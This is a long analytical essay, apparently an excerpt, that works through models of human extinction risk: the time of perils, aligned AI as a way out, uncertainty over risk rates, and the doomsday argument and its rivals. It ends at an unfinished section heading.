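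In the estimate, the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,087 a year for the next 100 years, or roughly one in ten over the century. It falls during the following 100 years, then stays at 1 in 10,000 a year forever. Adding up the survival probabilities from these inputs gives a future of nearly 8,900 years, slightly longer than the essay reports.

Almost all of that time comes from the third input. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year gives an average of 10,000 years, and humanity has about an 87% chance of surviving the first two centuries. Removing all risk during those centuries would raise the total only to about 10,200 years.

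The essay lowers Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century to about one in ten, then claims that today's risk cannot realistically be more than ten times the long-run average. The author admits that this limit is "highly subjective", and it is hard to reconcile with human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, so a present risk of 1 in 1,087 a year would be at least 80 times what humans faced for most of their history.

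One possible reply is that future centuries will be more dangerous than past ones because people will have better technology. The essay gives three reasons to expect this. Old threats remain, since an AI system that is safe at first might become unsafe later and would need guarding indefinitely. People will keep inventing new threats. Dangerous technology also keeps getting cheaper and easier to obtain. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall to zero, but they don't show that it will settle at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

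Economists' estimates of the annual risk differ by a similar factor. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that if this risk never changed, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. A tenth of it is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the same as the essay's long-run rate and would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

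With the essay's inputs, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds roughly a century to the expected human future, or about 12 billion lives at the essay's 125 million births a year. If today's risk were 100 times the long-run average instead of about ten, the expected future would be about 95,000 years and the same cut would add about ten centuries. The author later added that the rate "could be far too high (or low)" and that the aim was to promote this way of calculating, not the number itself.

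## What if the risk falls, or nobody knows its level?

Many people who think extinction risk is high this century don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves soon after they discover science, and that some learn to control this power while others perish. He called this stage the time of perils. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, surviving the next few centuries would give humanity a very long future, so helping it survive them would be worth far more than if the risk stayed constant.

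### A dangerous period that ends

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad turns the hypothesis into a formula. The risk is r per century for N centuries, counting this one, and r_low in every century after that. If every century has the same value, as in the Simple Model, the expected future in centuries is

V = [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × (1 − r_low)/r_low

The first term is the expected number of dangerous centuries that humanity survives. The second is the chance of surviving all of them, (1 − r)ᴺ, multiplied by the expected length of the safe period. If the risk is 5% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, the expected future is about 9,026 centuries, all but about two of them in the safe period.

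The measure in the standard example raises the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point. Humanity must still survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries before it reaches safety, so the measure adds

0.01 × { [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r + (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (1 − r_low)/r_low }

centuries to the expected future. The table gives the result for a 5% risk during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
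|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 63 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | 630 | 81 |
| 1 in a million | 9,500 | 6,300 | 810 |

Under a constant 5% risk, the same measure is worth only 0.2 centuries. It is worth 2,000 centuries only if the later risk is below about 1 in 210,000 per century when the danger ends after two centuries, or below about 1 in 2.5 million per century when the danger lasts fifty centuries.

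These are very low numbers. Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. If people removed every risk they create and only this natural risk remained, the measure would be at most 95 centuries. That is still about 780 billion lives at today's population, but a value in the thousands of centuries requires people to remove most of the natural risk too. A risk of 1 in 210,000 per century means one extinction every 21 million years on average, about five times as often as major mass extinctions have occurred.

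The more severe the danger, the sooner it must end for reducing it to be worth much. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century and a measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, or two percentage points. If the risk later falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, the measure is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

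Other dangers also reduce the value of lowering AI risk in the standard example. If pandemics, wars and other causes raise the total risk from 5% to 20% per century for ten centuries, and the risk then falls to 1 in 10,000 per century, removing one percentage point of AI risk is worth about 13 centuries instead of 63.

### Reasons to expect a fall

People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate argument.

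One such argument is that humanity will settle other planets. This would reduce natural risk, because an asteroid or a supervolcano is very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Thorstad replies that natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's overall estimate of one in six for this century, and that much of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI. Anyone able to send settlers to Mars could also send a pathogen there, and a small colony would probably not stop an AI system that had taken control of Earth.

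Settlements around distant stars would be safer. No threat could travel faster than light, so they might have years to prepare. Thorstad thinks it would take many millennia to reach this stage, which is too long to help someone who puts the risk at 20% per century. The delay matters less when the risk is lower. At 5% per century, a dangerous period of fifty centuries still leaves about a twelfth of the benefit that the measure would have if the danger ended after two centuries.

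Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks humanity could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people change little. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate how much particular virtues could help. A world government would represent twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and only about six times as many as China or India. He infers that unity could make reducing extinction risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far less than the hypothesis requires.

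This calculation leaves out an important benefit of unity. Rival states build dangerous weapons partly because they fear each other. A common government would care about more people, and it would also remove that motive. His doubts about patience are harder to answer. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they are.

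Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose if humanity dies out. They therefore have reason to move workers and research from consumer goods into safety. Aschenbrenner models the risk as

risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of the safety sector, and the exponents ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. If safety output grows fast enough compared with consumption, the risk may rise for some centuries but will eventually fall towards zero.

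Thorstad mainly objects that advances in technology, not consumption, cause the risks that worry people most. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, whereas in practice each country would prefer to let others pay for safety. The model gives a reason for people to spend more on safety as they get richer, but it doesn't show whether that spending would reduce the risk from AI a thousandfold.

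### Aligned AI as a way out

People worried about AI who expect the risk to fall usually give AI itself as the reason. If developers build aligned AI, meaning systems that reliably pursue what people want, those systems might prevent wars, contain pandemics and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined it in 2023. It divided the case for treating AI risk as overwhelmingly important into 18 premises, five of which concern whether aligned AI would bring risk down and keep it down:

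- Aligned AI can deal with all the other major risks.
- It can stop misaligned AI systems that people build later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever controls it.
- No unknown danger arrives before people or AI systems can prepare for it.

Rethink Priorities finds reasons to doubt each of them. Advanced AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption without being able to prevent it, and might make war between great powers more likely by speeding up arms races. Stopping every attempt to make a biological weapon might require more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might also have to make their systems less capable to keep them safe, leaving them less able to deal with other threats. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants would still be dangerous if the owner were a terrorist group.

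If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 0.56% chance of being true. At 50% each, the chance would be 0.00038%. Rethink Priorities warns against taking these numbers literally, because the premises are related and some may be unnecessary. For example, an AI system that can prevent pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a hostile AI system. Several of the premises concern ethics or the quality of future lives, not extinction. If we count only the five premises about lower risk, at 75% each and still treated as independent, the chance that all five are true is 24%.

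A 24% chance that all five premises hold is enough to make the measure in the standard example very valuable. If the risk would then fall to one in a million after two centuries, the measure would be worth about 2,250 centuries in expectation. Even if the premises held only in part, so that aligned AI left some dangers in place and the later risk was 1 in 10,000, the measure would still be worth 95 centuries. The doubts about aligned AI are therefore strong reasons not to count on a nearly endless future, but much weaker reasons to assume that today's risk will continue forever.

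If aligned AI would end the dangerous period, its arrival date also matters. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligent AI gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats, such as synthetic biology. If those other threats carry a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year and superintelligent AI would remove them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would reduce total risk only if the extra time lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

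Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI can carry out all AI research and development without human help by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates how valuable the future would be in each scenario if humanity avoids an AI takeover. The 2035 future comes out 30% to 50% more valuable than the 2027 one, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It also comes out 55% to 90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. A longer wait also adds years of exposure to engineered pandemics and war.

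On these figures, reducing the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought presents the comparison as a rough research note. The estimates rest on judgement and concern the quality of the future more than its length. A difference of less than a factor of two matters to someone choosing what to work on, but it is tiny compared with the difference between a later risk of 1% per century and one in a million per century.

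### More than one dangerous period

Humanity might survive the danger from AI and later face another threat that is just as serious. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán models this as a series of "great filters", periods of high risk with safer periods between them. The time of perils is the case with only one filter.

Working in years instead of centuries lets him study measures that work only for a short time. In one example with a single filter, humanity has a 20% chance of dying out over the next 100 years and a 0.01% chance in each later year. Halving the risk for the next five years adds 28.6 years to the expected future if everything ends after 10,000 years, and about 45 years without that cut-off.

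A second filter makes little difference. With Muñoz Morán's default settings, it lowers the value of reducing risk for one year by a little under a fifth, because humanity would probably survive it and most of the long future would remain. It raises the value of a measure that works for 2,000 years by about a fifth, presumably because the measure would still be working when the new danger arrived. Assumptions about growth matter far more. Under a time of perils, a one-year measure is worth about six million times as much if the value of each year grows with the cube of time as it is if that value stays constant.

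All these results assume a fairly high risk in the safe periods. At 0.01% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years. The gains are modest partly because this assumption rules out almost all very long futures.

Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of the future is finite in all his scenarios, even if the universe lasts forever. He compares each year's expected value with the previous year's. If the risk settles at some level above zero, the chance of surviving shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each year. Value that grows with the square or cube of time grows by a smaller and smaller percentage, so each year's expected value eventually falls by at least some fixed percentage, which keeps the total finite.

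The proof fails if the risk falls to zero. Suppose it is 5% this century and halves in every century after that. The risks add up to only 10%, so humanity has about a 90% chance of never going extinct, and in an endless universe its expected future is infinite. The proof also fails if value grows exponentially without limit. The real total is probably still finite, but because of physical limits on energy and matter rather than extinction risk.

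### Averaging over unknown rates

The calculations so far assume a known risk, but nobody knows the true rate. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman addressed a similar problem with discount rates, which reduce the value of future money. He argued that when the right rate is unknown, people should work out what a future sum is worth under each possible rate and then average those values, rather than average the rates. Over long periods, the lowest possible rate determines most of the average, because every higher rate has reduced the sum to almost nothing.

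The same mathematics applies to survival. If the risk per century is r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

p₁(1 − r₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − r₂)ⁿ + …

As n grows, the term with the lowest risk shrinks most slowly and eventually accounts for nearly the whole sum.

Suppose someone thinks the risk is the same in every century and is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. The expected future is 9 centuries at 10% and 9,999 at 0.01%, which average to about 5,000. Averaging the two risks first gives a risk of about 5% and an expected future of only 19 centuries, which is too low by a factor of more than 250.

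The person's view of the risk would also change if humanity survived:

| Centuries survived | Probability that the risk is 0.01% | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.01% |

A world with a 10% risk would probably have ended early, so long survival is evidence that the risk was low all along. The estimated risk therefore falls the longer the world survives, as it would in a time of perils, even though nothing has made the world safer.

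A long expected future does not by itself make it more valuable to reduce risk. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by one fifth is worth a fifth of a century, whether the constant risk per century is 10% or 0.01%. If those two levels are equally likely, the expected future is about 5,000 centuries, but the cut is still worth a fifth of a century on average. A cut of a full percentage point is impossible if the risk is only 0.01%.

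Uncertainty about the *later* risk adds a great deal to the value of lowering this century's risk. Suppose the risk this century is 5%, and the risk in every later century is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 5,000 more centuries, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 50 centuries. Using the average of the two later risks would give only 0.2 centuries.

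### Do we overestimate the future?

If the risk per century is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the *median* future is only about 50 centuries. By then, humanity will almost certainly be gone if the risk is 10%, and will almost certainly still exist if it is 0.01%. The mean is 100 times as long because the futures with a 0.01% risk are so long.

Humanity has only about a 30% chance of lasting 5,000 centuries, the mean length of its future, so someone who predicts that it will last that long will probably be wrong. The claim that "we overestimate the future" is true of anyone who treats the mean as the length they should expect to see. But it is not a valid criticism of the mean itself, which is the correct average to use when adding up expected lives. Replacing it with the median would leave out 99% of them.

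One objection is that the 50% chance of a 0.01% risk is an assumption, and that a permanently low risk needs positive evidence. If the chance is 1% instead, the mean falls to about 109 centuries and the median to about 7. If it is one in a million, the possibility of the low rate adds only about a year to the mean of nine centuries at the high rate.

There is little evidence for very low rates. Humanity's record of survival covers 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. A species would have an 82% chance of surviving that long at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and a 99.8% chance at 1 in a million. The record therefore doesn't show which rate is right, even though the measure in the standard example is worth about 100 times more under the lower one. The record also comes almost entirely from a time before nuclear weapons and AI. Any case for a very low future risk has to rest on arguments about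 what people and machines will be able to do.

Not knowing the risk doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose someone treats every constant risk between 0% and 100% per century as equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), so humanity has an even chance of dying out this century. Yet the expected future is infinite, because the sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. The infinite result depends entirely on rates very close to zero, even though the person claimed no particular knowledge about them.

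A risk ten times lower generally gives a future about ten times longer. Very low rates therefore dominate the expected length of the future unless people consider them correspondingly less likely. Thorstad is right that someone who relies on such rates should argue for them, but ignoring them also requires a strong claim. In the example with 10% and 0.01%, the low rate contributes more to the expected length than the high one if its probability is above about 0.09%. The doubts about space settlement, wiser institutions and aligned AI justify giving a rate of 0.01% much less than an even chance, but they hardly justify being 99.9% sure that the risk will never fall that far.

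## Does our place in human history suggest that little time is left?

We can't tell from humanity's 200,000-year survival whether extinction risk will ever fall to a very low level. The doomsday argument instead uses the number of people who have lived so far. Everyone alive in 2026 was born among the very first people if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, but at an unremarkable point in its history if it dies out within a few centuries. Supporters of the argument think this makes early extinction more likely than we would estimate from the known threats alone.

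The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but never published it, and the philosopher John Leslie began developing it in print in 1989. Another astrophysicist, J. Richard Gott, published a simpler version in 1993.

### Gott's rule

Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think that he had come at a special time, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the wall's life. The wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that middle half and a third of its age at the end. He therefore predicted, with 50% confidence, that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

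Gott assumes with 95% confidence that we are living in the middle 95% of humanity's lifetime, which would make its future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so by this rule it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott notes that the implied total lifespan is in line with those of other hominids and mammals. His original paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), also concludes that humanity is unlikely to colonise the Galaxy.

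The physicist Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the rule depends on assumptions about what is being predicted, although it appears to need none. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each possible lifetime T depends on its prior probability, which is how likely that lifetime seemed beforehand. Gott later chose a prior proportional to 1/T, which treats a lifetime of 10 to 100 years as being as likely as one of 10 million to 100 million years. The chance of arriving at any particular moment of a lifetime is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/T², so the chance that the total lifetime is more than x times the past is 1/x. Setting x to 40 gives Gott's upper limit, which the future has a 2.5% chance of exceeding.

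Few people would choose that prior for a wall or a play. Olum checked the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. For a show that has been open for four days, Gott's rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within the next 156 days, but the chance based on the records was only 78%. Gott had tested the rule on 44 New York shows, and all 36 that had closed by 1997 closed within his limits. Olum explains that very few of those shows were new, and that the rule works fairly well for older ones.

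He also thinks the rule fails to account for long-lasting things being more likely to be around when somebody looks. Suppose a physicist finds a radioactive nucleus and knows the average lifetime of that element. If she also treats her observation as a random moment in the nucleus's life, as Gott does, she will underestimate how much longer it is likely to last. Correcting for the greater chance of finding a long-lived nucleus removes the error exactly, and the nucleus's age then has no bearing on her estimate of its remaining life.

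### Counting births instead of years

Gott's range implies only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of extinction in the next century, far below the 5% in the standard example. Counting births instead of years changes the result a great deal. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Slightly more than half of those births took place in the last 2,000 years, about 1% of the time humans have existed. A randomly chosen person is therefore much more likely to live in a period with many people than in one with few, so a rule that treats us as randomly chosen people should count people rather than years.

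Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* estimates humanity's remaining time from the number of people born so far, 117 billion. With 50% confidence, between a third and three times that many people are still to be born, which would take between 295 and 2,659 years at the present rate of 132 million births a year. This method gives about a 10% chance of extinction within a century, roughly 200 times higher than when counting years.

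Population growth brings the limits closer. If there are b births a year now and the number grows at a rate g, the time until B more people have been born is

years = ln(1 + gB/b)/g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to the 50% and 95% ranges.

| Limit on future births | Years if births stay constant | Years at 0.1% growth a year | Years at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
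| 3 billion (95%, lower) | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| 39 billion (50%, lower) | 295 | 259 | 137 |
| 351 billion (50%, upper) | 2,659 | 1,297 | 332 |
| 4.6 trillion (95%, upper) | about 34,600 | about 3,570 | 585 |

If the population shrinks and then settles at a low level, the same number of births takes longer. At 10 million births a year, 351 billion births would take about 35,000 years. If fertility instead stays below replacement, as in the projections with 20 to 30 billion more births, humanity could stay within the 95% range without any catastrophe. The argument limits the number of future people, which we can convert into years only if we also know how many people will be alive.

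Much of the count of past births is guesswork, because demographic data are missing for more than 99% of human history. But doubling the count would only double the limits, a small change compared with the effect of 1% growth.

### Updating on birth rank

Carter and Leslie's version adjusts the probabilities people already hold. It depends on the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers in their reference class. The reference class is the group to which they compare themselves, for instance all humans who will ever live.

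*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* explains the reasoning with a hundred numbered cubicles. A coin toss decides whether all the cubicles have one person each or only the first ten do. You wake in cubicle 7. You had a one-in-ten chance of being there if ten people exist, and a one-in-a-hundred chance if a hundred do. You thought both outcomes of the toss equally likely before seeing the number, so you should now be about 91% confident that there are only ten people.

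The primer then compares two possible histories. In one, 2×10¹¹ people (200 billion) will ever live, and in the other 2×10¹⁴ (200 trillion). Suppose the threats to humanity lead someone to give the smaller total a prior probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. If they are a random sample from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 divided by the total. Their rank of about 117 billion is possible in both histories, so

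P(smaller total) = (0.05 ÷ 2×10¹¹) / (0.05 ÷ 2×10¹¹ + 0.95 ÷ 2×10¹⁴) ≈ 0.98

A person's birth rank is a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is correct, so the odds on that total go from 19 to 1 against to about 53 to 1 in favour, and its probability rises from 5% to 98%. At today's birth rate, someone who was 95% confident that humanity had about 1.5 million years left would become 98% confident that it had about 630 years left.

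The effect on the *expected* number of people is smaller, but still large. That number falls from 190 trillion to 3.9 trillion, and about 95% of what remains comes from the 2% chance of the larger total. Making the larger total even larger would barely raise the expected number, because the update makes a history with a thousand times as many people a thousand times less probable, which offsets its greater size. With a 5% prior on 200 billion people, the expected total cannot exceed 4 trillion, however many people the other history contains. Reaching 4 trillion would take about 29,000 more years at today's birth rate.

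The primer rejects the conclusion that reducing risk is pointless because humanity is doomed anyway. Lowering the prior probability of early extinction also lowers its probability after the doomsday update. In the standard example, suppose extinction from AI would leave a total of 200 billion people and survival would lead to 200 trillion. Cutting the prior risk from 5% to 4% adds about 2 trillion expected lives without the doomsday argument and about 1 trillion with it. The argument reduces larger estimates more. If survival would instead lead to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, the same cut adds 100 trillion expected lives without the argument but still only about 1 trillion with it.

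### Which group are we a sample from?

The choice of reference class may seem arbitrary. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) lists all humans, all mammals and all philosophers as possible classes. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal objects that changing the class could easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. He adds that our descendants might colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains. If that removes them from the class, the argument doesn't make colonisation any less likely.

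Defenders reply that each class supports a valid inference about itself. In *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), Fergus Simpson compares birth rank to latitude. He was born at about 56° north, and he thinks the number of people born further south in his town, his country or the world would be a reasonable estimate of the number born further north in the same place. For the whole world the estimate would be far too high, since few people live that far north, but a method that works for most people will fail for some.

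Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give this reply a mathematical form. For example, one class might be *Homo sapiens* and a larger one the whole genus *Homo*. A person's share of the genus equals the share of the genus that is *Homo sapiens* multiplied by the person's share of *Homo sapiens*. The same evidence can therefore support doomsday inferences about both groups without conflict. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman conclude that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough to cover the question.

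The choice of reference class matters little for the past. If the class also included 100 billion earlier hominins, both totals in the worked example would rise by 100 billion, and the probability of the smaller one would be 97% instead of 98%. The choice matters much more for the future. If the 200 trillion were mostly digital minds and the class excluded them, the two histories might contain the same number of people like us, in which case the probability would stay at 5%.

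Estimating how much value the future holds requires a reference class that covers every being whose life would count, including digital minds if they matter morally. According to Brewer and colleagues, people can't escape the argument by choosing a narrower class than the question requires. Gott makes a similar point when he asks people who expect our successors to be intelligent machines why they themselves are not intelligent machines.

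### Are we random samples at all?

No process picked today's people at random from everyone who will ever live, but Bostrom and Ćirković argue in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that self-sampling doesn't require one, because it is a rule about how confident to be. The primer defends the rule with a betting example. If 90 of 100 people are in blue cubicles and everyone bets that their own cubicle is blue, 90% of them win. If they all guess by tossing a coin, only about half win.

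Scientific American mentions the objection that a Stone Age thinker who used this reasoning would have predicted far too short a future. This is true but proves little. If humanity ended today, the 95% rule would have set the upper limit too low only for the first 2.5% of all humans, which is exactly the share of such mistakes it allows. But the rule's success rate is an average over everyone who will ever live. It doesn't show that the rule is reliable for people in 2026, who know a good deal about their own time, including that they have nuclear weapons and AI.

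Olum's examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a gambler about to throw fair dice has an even chance of winning. If she wins, she will pay for space colonies that raise the total number of humans from 200 billion to 200 trillion. Under the doomsday argument, her chance of winning is only about 0.1%, because winning would place her among the first tiny fraction of humanity. In another example, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and people firmly commit to settling space if it does, which would multiply the number of humans by a thousand. The argument reduces the chance of an explosion to under 1%. The same reasoning would apply even if the star had already exploded or failed to explode and its light had not yet reached Earth.

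Supporters must accept these results or explain why the argument applies to extinction but not to dice. Bostrom and Ćirković reject the results by changing the reference class. They let the class depend on what a person knows at a particular moment, so people who know they live early in history need not group themselves with people who know they live late. If the class contains all 117 billion people so far and nobody later in both histories, birth rank no longer favours the smaller total, and its probability stays at 5%. They conclude that the doomsday argument depends on assumptions that people are free to reject.

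Self-sampling also supports solipsism. If having fewer observers makes it more probable that you are any particular one of them, the best-supported hypothesis is that you are the only one. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) treats this as a reason to doubt the whole method. Brewer and colleagues accept that there is evidence for solipsism but consider it weak.

### The self-indication assumption

The best-known way to cancel the argument is the self-indication assumption, under which existing at all is evidence of many observers. One multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains, and this offsets the effect of learning one's birth rank whatever the totals are. In the worked example, the larger history contains a thousand times as many people, so the odds against the smaller total first rise from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Learning one's birth rank then divides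 those odds by a thousand, which returns them to 19:1 and the smaller total's probability to 5%.

Olum defends the first step with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin, picks ten volunteers at random from a large pool if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a separate numbered room. A volunteer who is picked should be 99% confident of tails, because the larger group was a hundred times as likely to include them. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, heads and tails are equally likely again.

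The doomsday argument requires a different arrangement, in which the experimenter guarantees you a place however the coin lands. You would then learn nothing about the coin from taking part, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms would make you 99% confident of heads. But she can't give this guarantee to all thousand people, since only ten take part if the coin lands heads. Olum thinks nobody has a reason to believe that they in particular were guaranteed to exist.

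The standard reply is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, which the evidence supports equally. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. His reason is that, by the self-indication assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

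Olum accepts that the philosopher could be right, but he suggests that theories of enormous universes might deserve a low prior. He compares them to a stranger who offers you more money tomorrow for one dollar today. You would refuse whether he promised ten dollars or ten million, so you must trust him less as the promise grows. Bostrom and Ćirković respond with a second story, in which both theories describe universes of the same size, but one universe has a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets heavily on the theory with more observers, loses, and remains so confident that he bets on it again. Lower priors for large universes wouldn't prevent this mistake.

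The story is a serious objection to self-indication, but it doesn't justify accepting the doomsday argument. *The Noonday Argument* points out that the doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, because it makes people extremely certain about distant places and times that nobody has observed. Someone who thought a future of 10¹⁶ people and one of 200 billion were equally likely would have to lower the chance of the larger one to about one in 50,000 without learning anything about AI, disease or war.

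The existence of aliens could also cancel the doomsday argument. If there are many civilisations and all their members belong to our reference class, most observers live in the long-lasting ones. According to the primer, this exactly offsets the argument's update towards a short future. Olum finds it very strange that humanity's prospects should depend on whether anyone lives in galaxies that can never affect ours.

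### The 2026 calculation

Neal's alternative avoids both assumptions. People use everything they know, including all their memories, and ask how probable it is that someone with exactly those memories exists. Suppose Alice remembers living in 2026. The number of people born after her doesn't change the chance that a person with her memories lived in 2026. She can rule out only totals smaller than her own birth rank, so the probability of the smaller total stays at 5%.

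Brewer and colleagues began with Neal's method but ended up disagreeing with it. They add a second question, which is how probable it is that Alice is the person doing the reasoning, given that she exists. They imagine a professor who writes a program that any observer could use to draw conclusions from their own memories. If N observers exist, the professor has no way to predict which of them is using it, so the chance that it is Alice is 1/N. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

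probability of Alice's evidence = ε × 1/N, if N is at least her birth rank

where ε is the tiny chance that the person with her birth rank has all her other characteristics. This is the doomsday argument's 1/N again, and nothing in the formula favours larger populations. Leaving Alice's birth rank out of her description at first would give her N possible places in history and so introduce a factor of N, but adding the rank afterwards would divide by N again.

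They say that this "mildly downweights very high possibilities for N", but the effect is mild only when the totals being compared are similar in size. In the worked example, it raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%. They also argue that strong prior evidence can outweigh the 1/N factor, using the example of the last survivor of a disaster, who knows that nobody will be born after her. By the same reasoning, she should lower her estimate of how many people lived before her, but she would have plenty of other evidence about the past. We have much less evidence about future populations, so the factor matters more in our case.

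The disagreement is over the second question. Neal leaves it out partly because it leads people in unusual positions, such as the last survivor, to odd conclusions. Brewer and colleagues include it because, without it, Alice would be almost certain that life is common in the universe just because she exists, which they consider presumptuous. Their paper explains clearly where the 1/N comes from, but the choice still depends on which strange conclusion seems worse.

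### Is it too unlikely that we decide the future?

An ethical version of the argument challenges the importance longtermists give to the present. If 10¹⁶ people will live after us, the 8.2 billion alive in 2026 are fewer than one in a million of everyone who will ever live. It would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be among the few whose choices decide whether those later people exist. Gott similarly argues that we are very unlikely to have been born in the century when a technological discovery guarantees humanity a billion-year future, because nearly everyone would be born after it.

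Under the strictest form of this objection, a larger future does not make reducing extinction risk more valuable. The chance that a random person belongs to the deciding generation is 8.2 billion divided by the number of people who will ever live. Multiplying that chance by the number of lives at stake gives about 8.2 billion, whatever the size of the future. One percentage point of extinction risk would then be worth about 82 million future lives, the same as when counting only people alive today.

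This calculation treats "we are early" and "we are influential" as if one random draw had to settle both, and it ignores what people already know about their position. We know that about 117 billion people have been born, so if the future is vast, we are certainly early. Anyone who could be wiped out before a vast future begins has some influence over whether it happens, so our influence is not a second coincidence on top of being early. People who think birth rank should change the odds have already allowed for the improbability of being early and should not count it again. Those who accept self-indication or Neal's method have no such reduction to make.

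The separate claim that this century matters far more than the next few does need evidence. If the dangerous period will last ten centuries, we should compare this century with the other nine, not with ten million centuries on a peaceful Earth. The arrival of nuclear weapons and advanced AI is reasonable evidence that people can now destroy themselves, but it is poor evidence of a vast future, because we would expect to see the same technologies just before an early extinction. The present danger can therefore explain why our choices matter without showing that 10¹⁶ lives depend on them.

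A person who is unsure which kind of reasoning is right could average the results, although it isn't obvious that rival rules of reasoning can be weighted this way. Suppose they give the doomsday argument a 90% chance of being correct. If survival leads to 10¹⁶ lives, the measure in the standard example is worth 1 trillion lives if the argument is right and 100 trillion if it is wrong, so the average is about 11 trillion. This is much less than 100 trillion, but more than nine tenths of it comes from the 10% chance that our birth rank is no evidence of how long humanity will last.

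## Do people overestimate the future they plan for?

People save for retirement, build railways and look for cures on the assumption that humanity will still be here to benefit, but few estimate how long humanity will last. An overestimate could make AI risk seem either less or more important than it is. People will see little to prevent if they take it for granted that humanity will survive this century, but they will see an enormous amount to protect if they assume that the survivors would have a billion years ahead of them.

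### What people say about extinction

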